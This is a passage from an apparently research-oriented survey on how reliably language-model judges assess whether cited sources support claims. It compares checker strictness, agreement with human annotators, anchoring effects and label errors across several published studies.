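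Judges tend to confuse "refuted" with "insufficient" unless the instructions forbid it. The prompt includes the rule "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and three worked examples. Even so, the judge sometimes answered "refuted" and then explained that the evidence did not mention the point. A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed those verdicts, 2.3% of the refutations, to "insufficient". A human annotator then checked 33 verdicts of each kind and agreed with 31 of the "insufficient" ones but only 27 of the "refuted" ones.

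Separate labels also help to find failed downloads and cut-off pages, because a careful judge will label these "insufficient". A sudden rise in "insufficient" verdicts is therefore a reason to check the saved text before blaming the system that wrote the claims.

### Thresholds on a score

Some judges return a score instead of a label, so someone has to choose which scores count as a pass. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) has a model rate support from 1 to 5 and treats 4 and 5 as full support, 3 as partial, and 1 and 2 as none. Accepting only a 5 would lower the support rate even if the model, the prompt and the pages stayed the same.

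The program that processes the verdict can also apply thresholds, and then the prompt alone doesn't show how strict the system is. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the judge answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient, and it rates its confidence in each passage. The program accepts "supported" only if the judge found at least one supporting passage with a confidence of 0.6 or more and reported that the evidence covers the claim's assertions. Otherwise, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

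Researchers often compare judges without fixing a threshold by using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen supported pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues calculated the AUC for seven older automatic measures on 12,681 pairs with human labels. The best overall, an entailment model called AutoAIS, had an AUC of 0.93 for telling full support from none, 0.82 for full from partial support, and 0.74 for partial support from none. With scores that overlap this much, a second threshold will not isolate the partly supported claims. Newer judges may separate them better, but a three-way verdict needs to be checked against human labels for partial support too.

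### Five checkers on the same answers

Goo and colleagues measured how these choices affect a published rate. They had four open models answer questions about the scientific literature using two research pipelines, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and without either. Five checkers then judged whether the cited passages supported the sentences. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest.

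A little of that range comes from the pipelines. The 3% figure is for the models without a pipeline, and the two pipelines scored a few points worse under every checker. But even on identical outputs, the strictest checker's rate was three to six times the most lenient checker's.

Goo and colleagues tested how strict all five checkers were on 208 pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels. Of these pairs, 66% are supported. The checkers were AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o, the judge that OpenScholar applies to its own citations, a judge from the RAGAS evaluation toolkit, and DeBERTa-NLI, a small entailment model. The share of pairs passed is calculated from the other figures. The AUC and its 95% interval are available only for the three checkers that return a score.

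| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pairs passed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 75% | 0.88 (0.84–0.93) |
| OpenScholar's judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 33% | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 21% | – |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 17% | 0.90 (0.85–0.94) |

DeBERTa-NLI ranks the pairs about as well as GPT-4o does. Its AUC is as high as the others', and all three intervals overlap. But it rejects three quarters of the supported pairs because its threshold for passing a pair is much higher. Lowering that threshold would recover many of the supported pairs but also cause more false acceptances.

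Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% consists of good citations that the strict checkers reject. That is probably right, but SciFact can't show how much. GPT-4o passed 93% of 300 citations from the pipelines. With its SciFact sensitivity of 0.46 and specificity of 0.92, it would pass at most 46% of any set, so its sensitivity must have been far higher on these citations. The models probably stayed close to the wording of the passages they cited, which makes support easier to recognize. The 300 citations have no human labels, so nobody knows which of the five rates is closest to the true one.

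The three checkers that return scores also disagreed about which citations were bad. Goo and colleagues report pairwise agreement of 0.90 to 0.96 on which citations are supported, but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag. The second figure is twice the number of citations that both checkers in a pair flagged, divided by the pair's total number of flags. For example, AttrScore-3B flagged 13 of the 300 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, but only 5 citations were flagged by both, which gives 10/33, or 0.30.

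Much of the high agreement on supported citations could be due to chance. These two checkers passed 96% and 93% of the citations, and they would still have scored about 0.94 if they had passed those shares at random. The difference in how many citations the checkers flagged also partly explains the low agreement on flags. DeBERTa-NLI flagged 53 citations and AttrScore-3B flagged 13, so their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa-NLI had flagged all 13 of those.

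GPT-4o and AttrScore-3B differ in more than strictness. If GPT-4o were simply a stricter version of AttrScore-3B, its 20 flags would include all 13 of AttrScore-3B's, but they include only 5. Moving the threshold would give the two checkers the same pass rate, but they would still flag different citations. Goo and colleagues therefore base their flagging rule on human labels, not any checker's default threshold.

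### Three judges on claims that cite videos

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found a similar spread with newer models. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,109 medical, economic and general questions and collected 11,943 claims, each citing one YouTube video. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 then judged each claim using the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The judges also received the rest of the answer, but only to work out what words like "it" referred to.

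The judges chose from seven labels, of which only the first counts as support:

- Supported: the claim is a valid summary of the source or follows from it.
- Overstated: it exaggerates how certain or general something is.
- Understated: it plays down what the source conveys.
- Contradicted: the source states the opposite.
- Unverifiable: it adds specific details that the source doesn't contain.
- Temporal mismatch: it refers to events after the upload date.
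- Emotion distortion: it misses sarcasm or tone.

The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% (Grok on medical claims) to 18.7% (GPT-5.2 on general claims). On the general claims, Gemini judged 6.0% unsupported and Grok 6.5%. Nearly all of the gap between GPT-5.2 and the other two comes from the label "overstated", which GPT-5.2 used for 60% of the general claims it rejected, compared with 11% for Grok and 6% for Gemini. If overstated claims counted as supported, the rates would be 5.6% for Gemini, 5.7% for Grok and 7.4% for GPT-5.2. All three judges had the same prompt, which defines overstatement with examples such as changing "some" to "all", yet they applied very different thresholds.

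The finer labels are less reliable than the yes-or-no verdicts. In one case, the transcript gave the share of autistic people in a subtype as 19%, while the claim gave 14%. The source contradicts the claim, but GPT-5.2 labelled the claim overstated, Grok labelled it unverifiable, and Gemini returned "unsupported", which wasn't one of the labels. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report that outright contradictions are a small minority of the failures. If judges often give wrong numbers other labels, there are more contradictions than the counts suggest.

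Some of the failures also reflect the fact that the judges had only text, not the video. In a follow-up on about 1,000 pairs, half of which had originally been judged supported, Gemini 3 Flash was given the video as well as the text. It accepted 62.6%, so roughly an eighth of the pairs moved from unsupported to supported. The pictures or on-screen text probably backed some of these claims.

For validation, one annotator labeled 102 claims and another labeled 101. The judges agreed with them as follows.

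| Agreement with | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 80.4% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Annotator 2 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% |

These percentages come from samples that the researchers chose so that Gemini had accepted about half of the claims and rejected the other half. Gemini rejected only 4.7% of all claims in the audit, so rejections are about ten times as common in the samples. The percentages therefore don't measure the judges' accuracy on the full set of claims.

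The samples also provide little evidence about claims that Gemini wrongly accepted. Annotator 2 found no errors among the 50 that Gemini had accepted, but a sample that small is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Since Gemini accepted 95% of all claims, errors at that rate would more than double the number of unsupported ones. GPT-5.2's higher figures could therefore be partly right. But Annotator 1 accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected, which suggests that GPT-5.2 is sometimes too strict. Checking a random sample of claims that GPT-5.2 called overstated and Gemini accepted would be a better way to decide between them.

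### What a published support rate has to state

A figure such as "12% of citations are unsupported" can't be compared with another study's figure unless both studies report the judge's model and version, its full prompt, the labels, and the rule for turning labels or scores into a pass. They also need to report what text the judge read and how they counted sources it could not read. *InsightRAG* counts references that it can't verify as unsupported without asking the judge, while other studies leave those claim-source pairs out.

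These details show whether two rates were measured the same way, but not how far either is from the rate human labels would give. To estimate that, a study needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity on human-labeled pairs from the same systems and kinds of pages, along with the number of pairs and how the researchers chose them.

If the goal is only to compare two systems, running one judge on both sets of outputs is simpler. Both systems then face the same strictness, although the ranking may still depend on it. If one system mostly exaggerates and the other mostly invents details, GPT-5.2 might score the second higher, and Gemini the first. Running a second judge or reporting the failures by type would reveal this.

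Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello released every claim, transcript, verdict and label, so a reader who thinks that overstated claims should pass, or that only contradictions should fail, can recalculate the rate without running a judge again.

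## How often model judges agree with human annotators

Published rates of agreement between model judges and human annotators range from about 50% to more than 90%. Studies differ in the quality of their judges, but also in their label scales, samples and annotators, which can affect the rate as much as the judge does.

### GPT-4o and the TREC 2024 annotators

The largest comparison is the TREC 2024 study by Thakur and colleagues, which covers 45 sets of answers from competing systems. Annotators trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organizes TREC, read one sentence of an answer and the first passage cited for it, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose full, partial or no support. GPT-4o received the same text and returned a label without an explanation. For 22 of the questions, the annotators worked without seeing GPT-4o's label. They chose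 the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of the 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage from these questions.

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, compares the model and human labels. The table gives each combination of labels as a percentage of all pairs.

| Annotator's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
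|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Partial support | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Full support | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

GPT-4o gave the higher label on 30.8% of pairs and the annotator did on 13.2%, so GPT-4o was more lenient in 70% of the disagreements. In the most common disagreement, which accounted for 15.1% of pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial" and the annotator chose "No Support". The sentence in one such pair described Taylor Swift as having become less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source who said after a break-up that "now she's way less naive". The instructions reserved "No Support" for completely irrelevant passages, so GPT-4o's "partial" looks like the better label. GPT-4o was clearly wrong in other cases. Thakur and colleagues report that it sometimes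 chose "partial" when the passage shared only a theme with the sentence, overlooked details at the end of a sentence, and treated police and security specialists as the same.

Most users of a model judge want a yes-or-no verdict, which requires merging two of the three labels. The results below follow from the table above.

| | Full support or not | Any support or none |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 74% | 75% |
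| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 93% |
| Specificity | 73% | 39% |

For the first column, the annotators and GPT-4o both chose "full" for 30.4% of pairs and neither did for 43.5%, so they agreed on 73.9%. The annotators chose "full" for 40.8% of pairs and GPT-4o for 46.1%, so they would agree on 50.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.739 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.47.

The two agreement figures are nearly the same, but the judge's errors differ greatly between the two columns. If partial support counts as a pass, GPT-4o accepts 61% of the pairs in which the annotators found no support, so it would be poor at detecting bad citations even though it agrees with the annotators three quarters of the time. Under the stricter rule, its errors are more balanced, but the annotators gave a lower label to about a third of the pairs that it called fully supported (15.7 of 46.1).

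### When annotators see the model's label

For the other 14 questions, the annotators saw GPT-4o's label next to each of 4,165 pairs and could keep or change it. Exact agreement rose from 56% to 72%, and agreement on whether a claim was fully supported rose from 74% to 82%.

Part of this rise is probably due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. The table shows how often annotators chose the same label as GPT-4o, broken down by GPT-4o's label. The percentages are calculated from the published results for each condition.

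| GPT-4o's label | Annotators working from scratch | Annotators who saw the label |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 84% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| Full support | 66% | 76% |

Agreement rises most for "partial", the label that people find hardest to apply consistently. An unsure annotator has little reason to change a label that looks defensible. Annotators still rejected some of the labels they were shown. The share of pairs that GPT-4o called fully supported and the annotator called unsupported stayed about the same, at 5.9% when annotators worked from scratch and 6.3% when they could see GPT-4o's label.

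There are two other possible explanations. The questions differed between the two conditions, so the second set may have been easier. Seeing the model's label may also have made the annotators more accurate, because a "full support" label gives someone who missed the relevant sentence a reason to look again. To distinguish anchoring from a real gain in accuracy, researchers could give both groups the same pairs and show some annotators a deliberately wrong label. If annotators chose the wrong label more often after seeing it, that would indicate anchoring.

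Showing annotators the model's label is a poor way to test the model, though it may be a reasonable way to produce labels quickly. Saeed and Razniewski's check on their encyclopedia claims has the same weakness, because their expert saw the judge's verdict along with the evidence and answered whether they agreed with the verdict. The agreement they report might have been lower if the expert had labeled the claims before seeing the verdicts.

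### A second look at the disagreements

An annotator's label can also be wrong. To find out how often, Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disagreements between model and annotator for each question, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch.

| Condition | New label matched GPT-4o | New label matched the first annotator |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-4o's label visible | 52% | 37% |

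The new annotator chose the third label in the remaining cases. Thakur and colleagues take the result as a sign that a model can be a reliable alternative to human annotators for this task.

The result suggests that the 56% understates GPT-4o's quality. If the new annotator had accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the first annotator agreed, the new annotator would have matched GPT-4o on about 78% of all the pairs labeled from scratch (56% plus 51% of the remaining 44%) and the first annotator on about 70%. Both figures are probably too high, because nobody re-judged the pairs on which the two agreed and some of those shared labels are presumably wrong.

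The new annotator may also have been lenient, having labeled half of the sample as fully supported. GPT-4o had given the higher label in about 70% of disagreements, so an annotator who always picked the higher of the two labels, without reading anything, would side with GPT-4o about 70% of the time. The new annotator's agreement with GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o was right. With only one new annotator, it's impossible to tell whether that person read more carefully or just labeled more generously. Having two or three people settle the disputed pairs by discussion would have given a better answer.

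The kappa values from this exercise don't show how often two people agree on TREC pairs in general, because the sample contains only pairs on which the first annotator and GPT-4o disagreed, which leaves out all the easy cases. For the pairs labeled from scratch, kappa between the new annotator and the first one was −0.03, meaning that they agreed no better than chance on those pairs.

### Lenient and strict judges in smaller studies

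Hwang and colleagues tested a judge that was much more lenient. Their benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the citations in AI-written reports on computer science. In a first round, experts chose which claims to check, and they chose different claims from the judge, so a difference in scores could have come from the choice of claims rather than disagreement about support. In a second round, 15 researchers in AI and language processing therefore used the excerpts supplied with the citations to assess 80 claims that the judge had also assessed.

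The judge and the researchers agreed on whether a claim was fully supported 69% of the time, and on whether an individual citation supported its claim 75% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge passed a claim that the researcher failed. This happened with about 26% of all claims in the sample, and the reverse happened with about 5%, so the share of claims rated fully supported was about 22 percentage points higher for the judge than for the researchers.

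The researchers often found claims from Elicit, an AI research assistant, confusing. Excluding Elicit's claims raised agreement to 75% for full support and 81% for single citations, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement. The instructions required every aspect of a claim to have support, so a person who can't tell what a claim means will probably fail it. The judge seems to have interpreted such claims in a way that let them pass, which is an error only if unclear claims should fail.

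An automated scorer was much stricter than human annotators in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), which compares two ways for a model to answer questions about 24 research papers. Two people checked 100 cited claims. The first passed 78 and the second passed 82, while the scorer passed 32. The scorer agreed with the first annotator on 54 claims and with the second on 50. These numbers are possible only if each annotator also passed all 32 claims that the scorer passed, so in every disagreement the scorer rejected a claim that the annotator had passed.

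The human check also revealed that the program had cut the evidence from one of the two systems to its first 1,500 characters, so the scorer had never seen much of the text that supported the claims. After Cochran corrected this, agreement rose to between 65% and 69%, still below the minimum he had set in advance for trusting the scorer. Without human labels, the low support rate would have seemed to reflect the systems' performance.

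Agreement was much higher in a validation from September 2026. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach word-for-word quotes to their claims. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, judged whether the quotes supported each claim fully, partially or not at all. Two annotators labeled 70 of these claim-quote pairs. The judge agreed with the first annotator on 91% of them (kappa 0.86) and with the second on 89% (kappa 0.81).

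In all the remaining disagreements, 6 with one annotator and 8 with the other, the judge gave the lower label, so it was slightly strict. Both annotators confirmed all 30 pairs that it had called fully supported, but with a sample this small, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 10%.

Wang and colleagues checked the judgments of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, against their own labels for 200 statements. They labeled the statements without knowing which model had written each one or how long the cited pieces were. On whether the cited text as a whole supports the statement, agreement was 82.5% and kappa was 0.64. The figures they emphasize, 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.71, are for a combined score that also measures whether each cited piece is relevant.

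### How often people agree with each other

Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling for the judge, reasoning that a model can't match human labels better than humans match each other. Cochran's two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims, with a kappa of 0.81, but the scorer was far below that on the same claims, at 65% to 69%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators agreed on 91% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.85, which means the judge matched human labels about as well as a third person would. In the video audit by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, the two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims that both had labeled, about as often as the judges agreed with them.

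Agreement can be much lower on Wikipedia citations. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers checked 160 claims from articles about ten people against the cited sources. Two of them rated each claim on a scale from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle graded scores and more than two raters. Adding GPT-4o-mini as another rater raised alpha to 0.65, which implies that the model agreed with the people more than they agreed with each other. The researchers then used the model to label about 100,000 claims and found that 26.5% had no support in the sources.

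A judge can exceed the ceiling by giving scores that fall between those of the annotators. If one person rates a claim 0 and another rates it 1, a model that answers 0.5 is closer to both of them than they are to each other. Walden and colleagues also used the same 160 claims to choose the prompt, so the 0.65 is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new claims.

GPT-4 agreed with physicians' consensus on whether sources supported medical statements more often than the physicians agreed with each other, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). The physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources for an earlier version of SourceCheckup, a pipeline that used GPT-4 as the judge. Members of the SourceCheckup team wrote the article. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes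 a later version, which the team used on 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models.

This comparison favors the judge, because a consensus of physicians is more reliable than any one physician. Suppose each physician is right on 90% of pairs and their errors are independent. Two physicians then agree on 82% of pairs, either because both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or because both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1). The majority verdict of three physicians is right on 97% of pairs. The table shows how often judges of different quality would agree with each standard.

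| Judge's true accuracy | Agreement with one physician | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 77% | 82% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% |
| 100% | 90% | 97% |

A judge no better than a single physician would agree with the consensus 88% of the time, while two physicians agree with each other 82% of the time. Even a judge that is right only 84% of the time would agree with the consensus 82% of the time. Real errors tend to fall on the same difficult pairs, which reduces the judge's advantage but doesn't remove it. A fairer method would compare each physician with the consensus of the others and treat the judge in the same way.

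The last row shows that a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. A perfect judge would agree with a single physician on 90% of pairs, more than a second physician would. But a score above the human figure doesn't prove that the judge is better than people, because the judge may just be closer to the average opinion.

Seo and colleagues also compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the majority label of three annotators, using 200 samples for each of five tasks. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. The annotators' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.81. The tasks sort citations by several properties, including support, so these figures are only partly comparable with the others in this section.

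### Why the figures differ

The table puts the studies side by side. A dash means that no figure is available for agreement between people on the same pairs.

| Study | Judge | Sample and annotators | Labels | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues, from scratch | GPT-4o | 6,742 pairs, NIST annotators | Three levels | 56%; 74% for full support or not | – |
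| Thakur and colleagues, label visible | GPT-4o | 4,165 pairs, NIST annotators | Three levels | 72%; 82% for full support or not | – |
| Stanford HAI | GPT-4 | Hundreds of statements, physicians | Supported or not | Higher than between physicians | – |
| Walden and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 160 Wikipedia claims, the researchers | Scale from −1 to 1 | Alpha 0.65 with the model included | Alpha 0.54 |
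| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 claims, 15 researchers | Fully supported or not | 69% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-Next-80B | 200 statements, the researchers | Fully supported or not | 82.5%, kappa 0.64 | – |
| Cochran | Automated scorer, corrected | 100 claims, two annotators | Supported or not | 65–69% | 94%, kappa 0.81 |
| Seo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 200 samples per task, three annotators | Five different tasks | Kappa 0.79–0.88 | Alpha at least 0.81 |
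| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70 pairs, two annotators | Three levels | 89–91%, kappa 0.81–0.86 | 91%, kappa 0.85 |

Changing only the number of labels raises GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators from 56% to 74% on identical verdicts, so the table can't be read as a ranking of judges.

The length of the text that the judge has to read also differs. The quotes in the study by Zhang and colleagues average between about 110 and 200 characters, depending on the model that chose them, so there is little to overlook. The TREC passages are several times longer, and a web page can be hundreds of times longer. None of the high figures in the table comes from judging whole web pages. In the sample labeled by Wang and colleagues, agreement on support was 86% when the cited pieces were one or two sentences long and 79% when they were 16 or 32 sentences long. Agreement would be expected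 to fall with longer text, but most of these groups had fewer than about 70 statements, so the difference could be chance.

Agreement also depends on how the pairs are chosen. Zhang and colleagues picked 30 pairs that their judge had called fully supported, 30 that it had called partially supported, and 10 that it had called neither. Very few of the claims they gave the judge fell into the last group, so the sample contains a much larger share of clear failures than usual. TREC's pairs came from whatever the systems wrote.

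A judge may agree less with outside annotators, who have only the instructions, than with annotators who designed the study. The designers know what each label is supposed to mean and may have written the judge's prompt with the same understanding. Expertise may also lower agreement. In their first round, Hwang and colleagues had experts compare reports by how well the citations supported the claims. The judge and the experts picked the same report 63% of the time when the question was near the expert's field, and 53% when the experts had written the question themselves on a topic they knew closely. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature expect more from a citation. The samples were small, at 60 and 75 comparisons, so this is weak evidence.

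Finally, a vague question produces low agreement even between models. In Cochran's study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 26 answers from 1 to 10 on several criteria. One criterion was how well an answer connected different papers, which the instructions defined in terms that a judge could count. The rank correlation between the two models on this criterion was 0.81. On "groundedness", a general impression of whether the claims came from the sources, it was 0.04, partly because Gemini gave nearly every answer close to 10. A judge that gives a separate verdict on each claim avoids most of this problem.

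Several of these factors change at once from study to study, so the table can't show how much each contributes. Estimates from the smaller samples are also imprecise. For example, the 69% from Hwang and colleagues has a margin of error of about ±10 points. Most of the judges are older or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may well do better.

### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

GPT-4o and the TREC annotators ranked the 45 competing systems in nearly the same order, although they often disagreed about single pairs. Thakur and colleagues measured the similarity of the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that GPT-4o and the annotators ranked in the same order minus the share that they ranked in opposite orders. For the pairs labeled from scratch, tau was 0.88 for citation precision and 0.89 for recall. A tau of 0.88 means that they agreed on the order of about 94%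 of system pairs. For the scores of single answers, tau was only 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall.

Judges rank systems more accurately than single answers mostly because a system's score averages over about 150 labeled pairs, while an answer's score averages over only about 7. Suppose a judge has GPT-4o's sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 73% for full support, and its errors are independent. If one system has 90 supported pairs out of 150 and another has 60, the judge passes about 14 more pairs for the first system on average and ranks the two correctly about 97% of the time. If one answer has 6 supported sentences out of 10 and another has 4, the judge passes only one more sentence for the better answer on average. It ranks the two answers correctly about 60% of the time and incorrectly a little under a quarter of the time, and the rest are ties.

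The rankings agreed less well when the annotators saw GPT-4o's labels, with a tau of 0.79 for precision and 0.82 for recall, even though agreement on single pairs was higher. This may be because there were only 14 questions instead of 22, so each system's score was based on fewer pairs.

An agreement figure also doesn't show how far off a judge's support rate is, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. If the annotators were right, GPT-4o misjudged full support on 26% of the TREC pairs, but its support rate was only 5 points too high because it wrongly accepted 15.7% of pairs and wrongly rejected 10.4%. The judge tested by Hwang and colleagues was wrong slightly more often, on 31% of claims, but its rate was about 22 points too high because nearly all its errors were wrong acceptances.

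Saeed and Razniewski argue that their totals are trustworthy despite errors on single claims because those errors cancel out. But they observed this in a sample with equal numbers of supported, refuted and insufficient verdicts. In the articles they studied, most claims were supported and few were refuted. The errors may not cancel out in that mix, so the estimate needs weights that match each group's real share of the claims.

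A ranking of models can stay nearly the same even when the judge is much stricter. Zhang and colleagues reran their evaluation with Grok 4.3 as the judge. Grok found full support less often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all 14 models, by 5 to 20 points, and the kappa between the two judges on individual claims was only 0.53 to 0.68. Yet the two judges put 86 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order. The high agreement with human annotators applies only to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so readers can't assume that Grok's support rates are equally accurate.

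Averaging over more pairs removes a judge's random errors, but not errors that consistently favor one system. Hwang and colleagues found an example when they compared their benchmark's overall scores, which combine citation quality with other measures, with experts' preferences. The experts ranked Elicit fifth of six systems, while the benchmark ranked it second. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 with Elicit and 0.70 without it. They suspect that their reformatting of Elicit's reports contributed to the experts' low ranking, so the judge's errors may not explain the whole difference.

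A judge's errors distort results more when a single rejected statement makes a whole answer fail. Wu and colleagues report that between 50% and 90% of the models' answers to medical questions were not fully supported, and they count an answer as fully supported only if every statement in it has support. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported statements, an answer with ten supported statements has a 40% chance of failing (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while the support rate for those statements falls by only 5 points.

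## Errors and ambiguity in the human labels

When a judge and a human label disagree, one of them is wrong, unless the claim and page allow either verdict. Annotators also make mistakes, as the second look at the TREC labels suggested, but most studies count every disagreement as the judge's error.

As a judge becomes more accurate, a larger share of its apparent errors are really errors by the annotators. Suppose that 7% of the labels in a test set are wrong and that the judge's errors are independent of the annotators'. A judge that is right on 85% of pairs disagrees with the labels on 19.9% of them, and the label is wrong in 30% of those disagreements. A judge that is right on 95% of pairs disagrees with the labels on only 11.3%, and the label is wrong in 59% of those disagreements.

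### Rechecking 1,749 labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for labeling errors in 14 public benchmarks of claims and source documents. They first had a model discard claims that nobody could check without more context, such as "The band will be inducted anyway." This removed about 42% of the candidates. They then sampled 1,749 claim-document pairs, about half of them supported and half unsupported.

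To avoid rereading every pair, they used models to find pairs with questionable labels. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each pair and explained their verdicts. On about 40% of pairs, at least one verdict differed from the label. GPT-4o-mini then used three separate prompts to check whether each explanation covered every part of the claim, led to the stated verdict, and was sound at every step. The 344 pairs that passed all three checks went to human reviewers.

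Two reviewers, from a group of five of the researchers, read each pair along with the model's explanation and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. If both found it correct and saw nothing debatable, the pair counted as mislabeled. If both found it incorrect and saw nothing debatable, it counted as a model error. All other pairs counted as ambiguous, after a second check of 171 cases in which a reviewer might have made a mistake.

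Of the disagreements that people reviewed, 117 were mislabeled pairs, 159 were ambiguous and only 68, about a fifth, were clear model errors. In nearly half of those errors, the model missed a detail. For example, GPT-4o accepted a claim that a racing manager was his father's "youngest son", although the document didn't give the order of birth.

The researchers corrected the 117 labels and moved the ambiguous pairs into a separate set called GrayFacts, leaving 1,590 pairs in ClearFacts. Mislabeled and ambiguous pairs made up 16% of the sample, but the researchers warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data. The problems varied widely between datasets. Only 1 of 90 pairs from SciFact was ambiguous, while in one set of news summaries, corrections and removals reduced the number of "unsupported" pairs from 47 to 21.

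### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo, Han and colleagues sorted nearly all the ambiguous pairs into four groups:

- Contextual (38%): the document leaves out or only hints at something in the claim. An article about a fashion photographer calls him "Richardson", while the claim is about Terry Richardson.
- Linguistic (30%): a word or phrase has more than one reasonable reading. After an offensive tweet by a betting company, a spokesperson said that it was a joke and "no offense was meant". The claim is that the company apologized.
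- Knowledge (20%): the reader needs a fact that the document doesn't give. A description of the Araona language lists its consonants in phonetic symbols, and the claim says that they include the Spanish ñ. The reader has to know which symbol stands for that sound.
- Numerical (10%): the verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable. The document gives the average weight of an American man as 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198".

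The last example hardly seems ambiguous, since "around" allows for rounding. Clear instructions could resolve many of the others, for example by stating whether the judge may use specialist knowledge or work out a person's identity from context. But no general rule will settle whether "no offense was meant" is an apology. Either verdict is defensible, so that pair shouldn't count for or against a judge.

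### MiniCheck's fall in the rankings

Cleaning the labels changed which models looked best. The table gives macro F1, multiplied by 100, for nine models prompted without examples. MiniCheck is a dedicated checker with 7 billion parameters. "R1" marks models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1.

| Model | Before cleaning (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
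| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth because it gained less than any other model. It went from leading o1 by 0.7 points to trailing it by 4.2. Its exact rank is less certain, since it trails R1-Llama by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

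Most of the models score around 10 on GrayFacts against the original labels, although random guessing would score above 40. These low scores probably result from how the pairs were selected. Each pair is in the set because a model disagreed with its label, and similar models tend to disagree with it too. Seo, Han and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, but inconsistent labels would pull scores toward chance, not far below it. MiniCheck agreed with the labels more often, so it lost an advantage when the ambiguous pairs were removed. That agreement doesn't mean it had judged the pairs correctly, because both verdicts were debatable.

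### Worked examples and claims that need several steps

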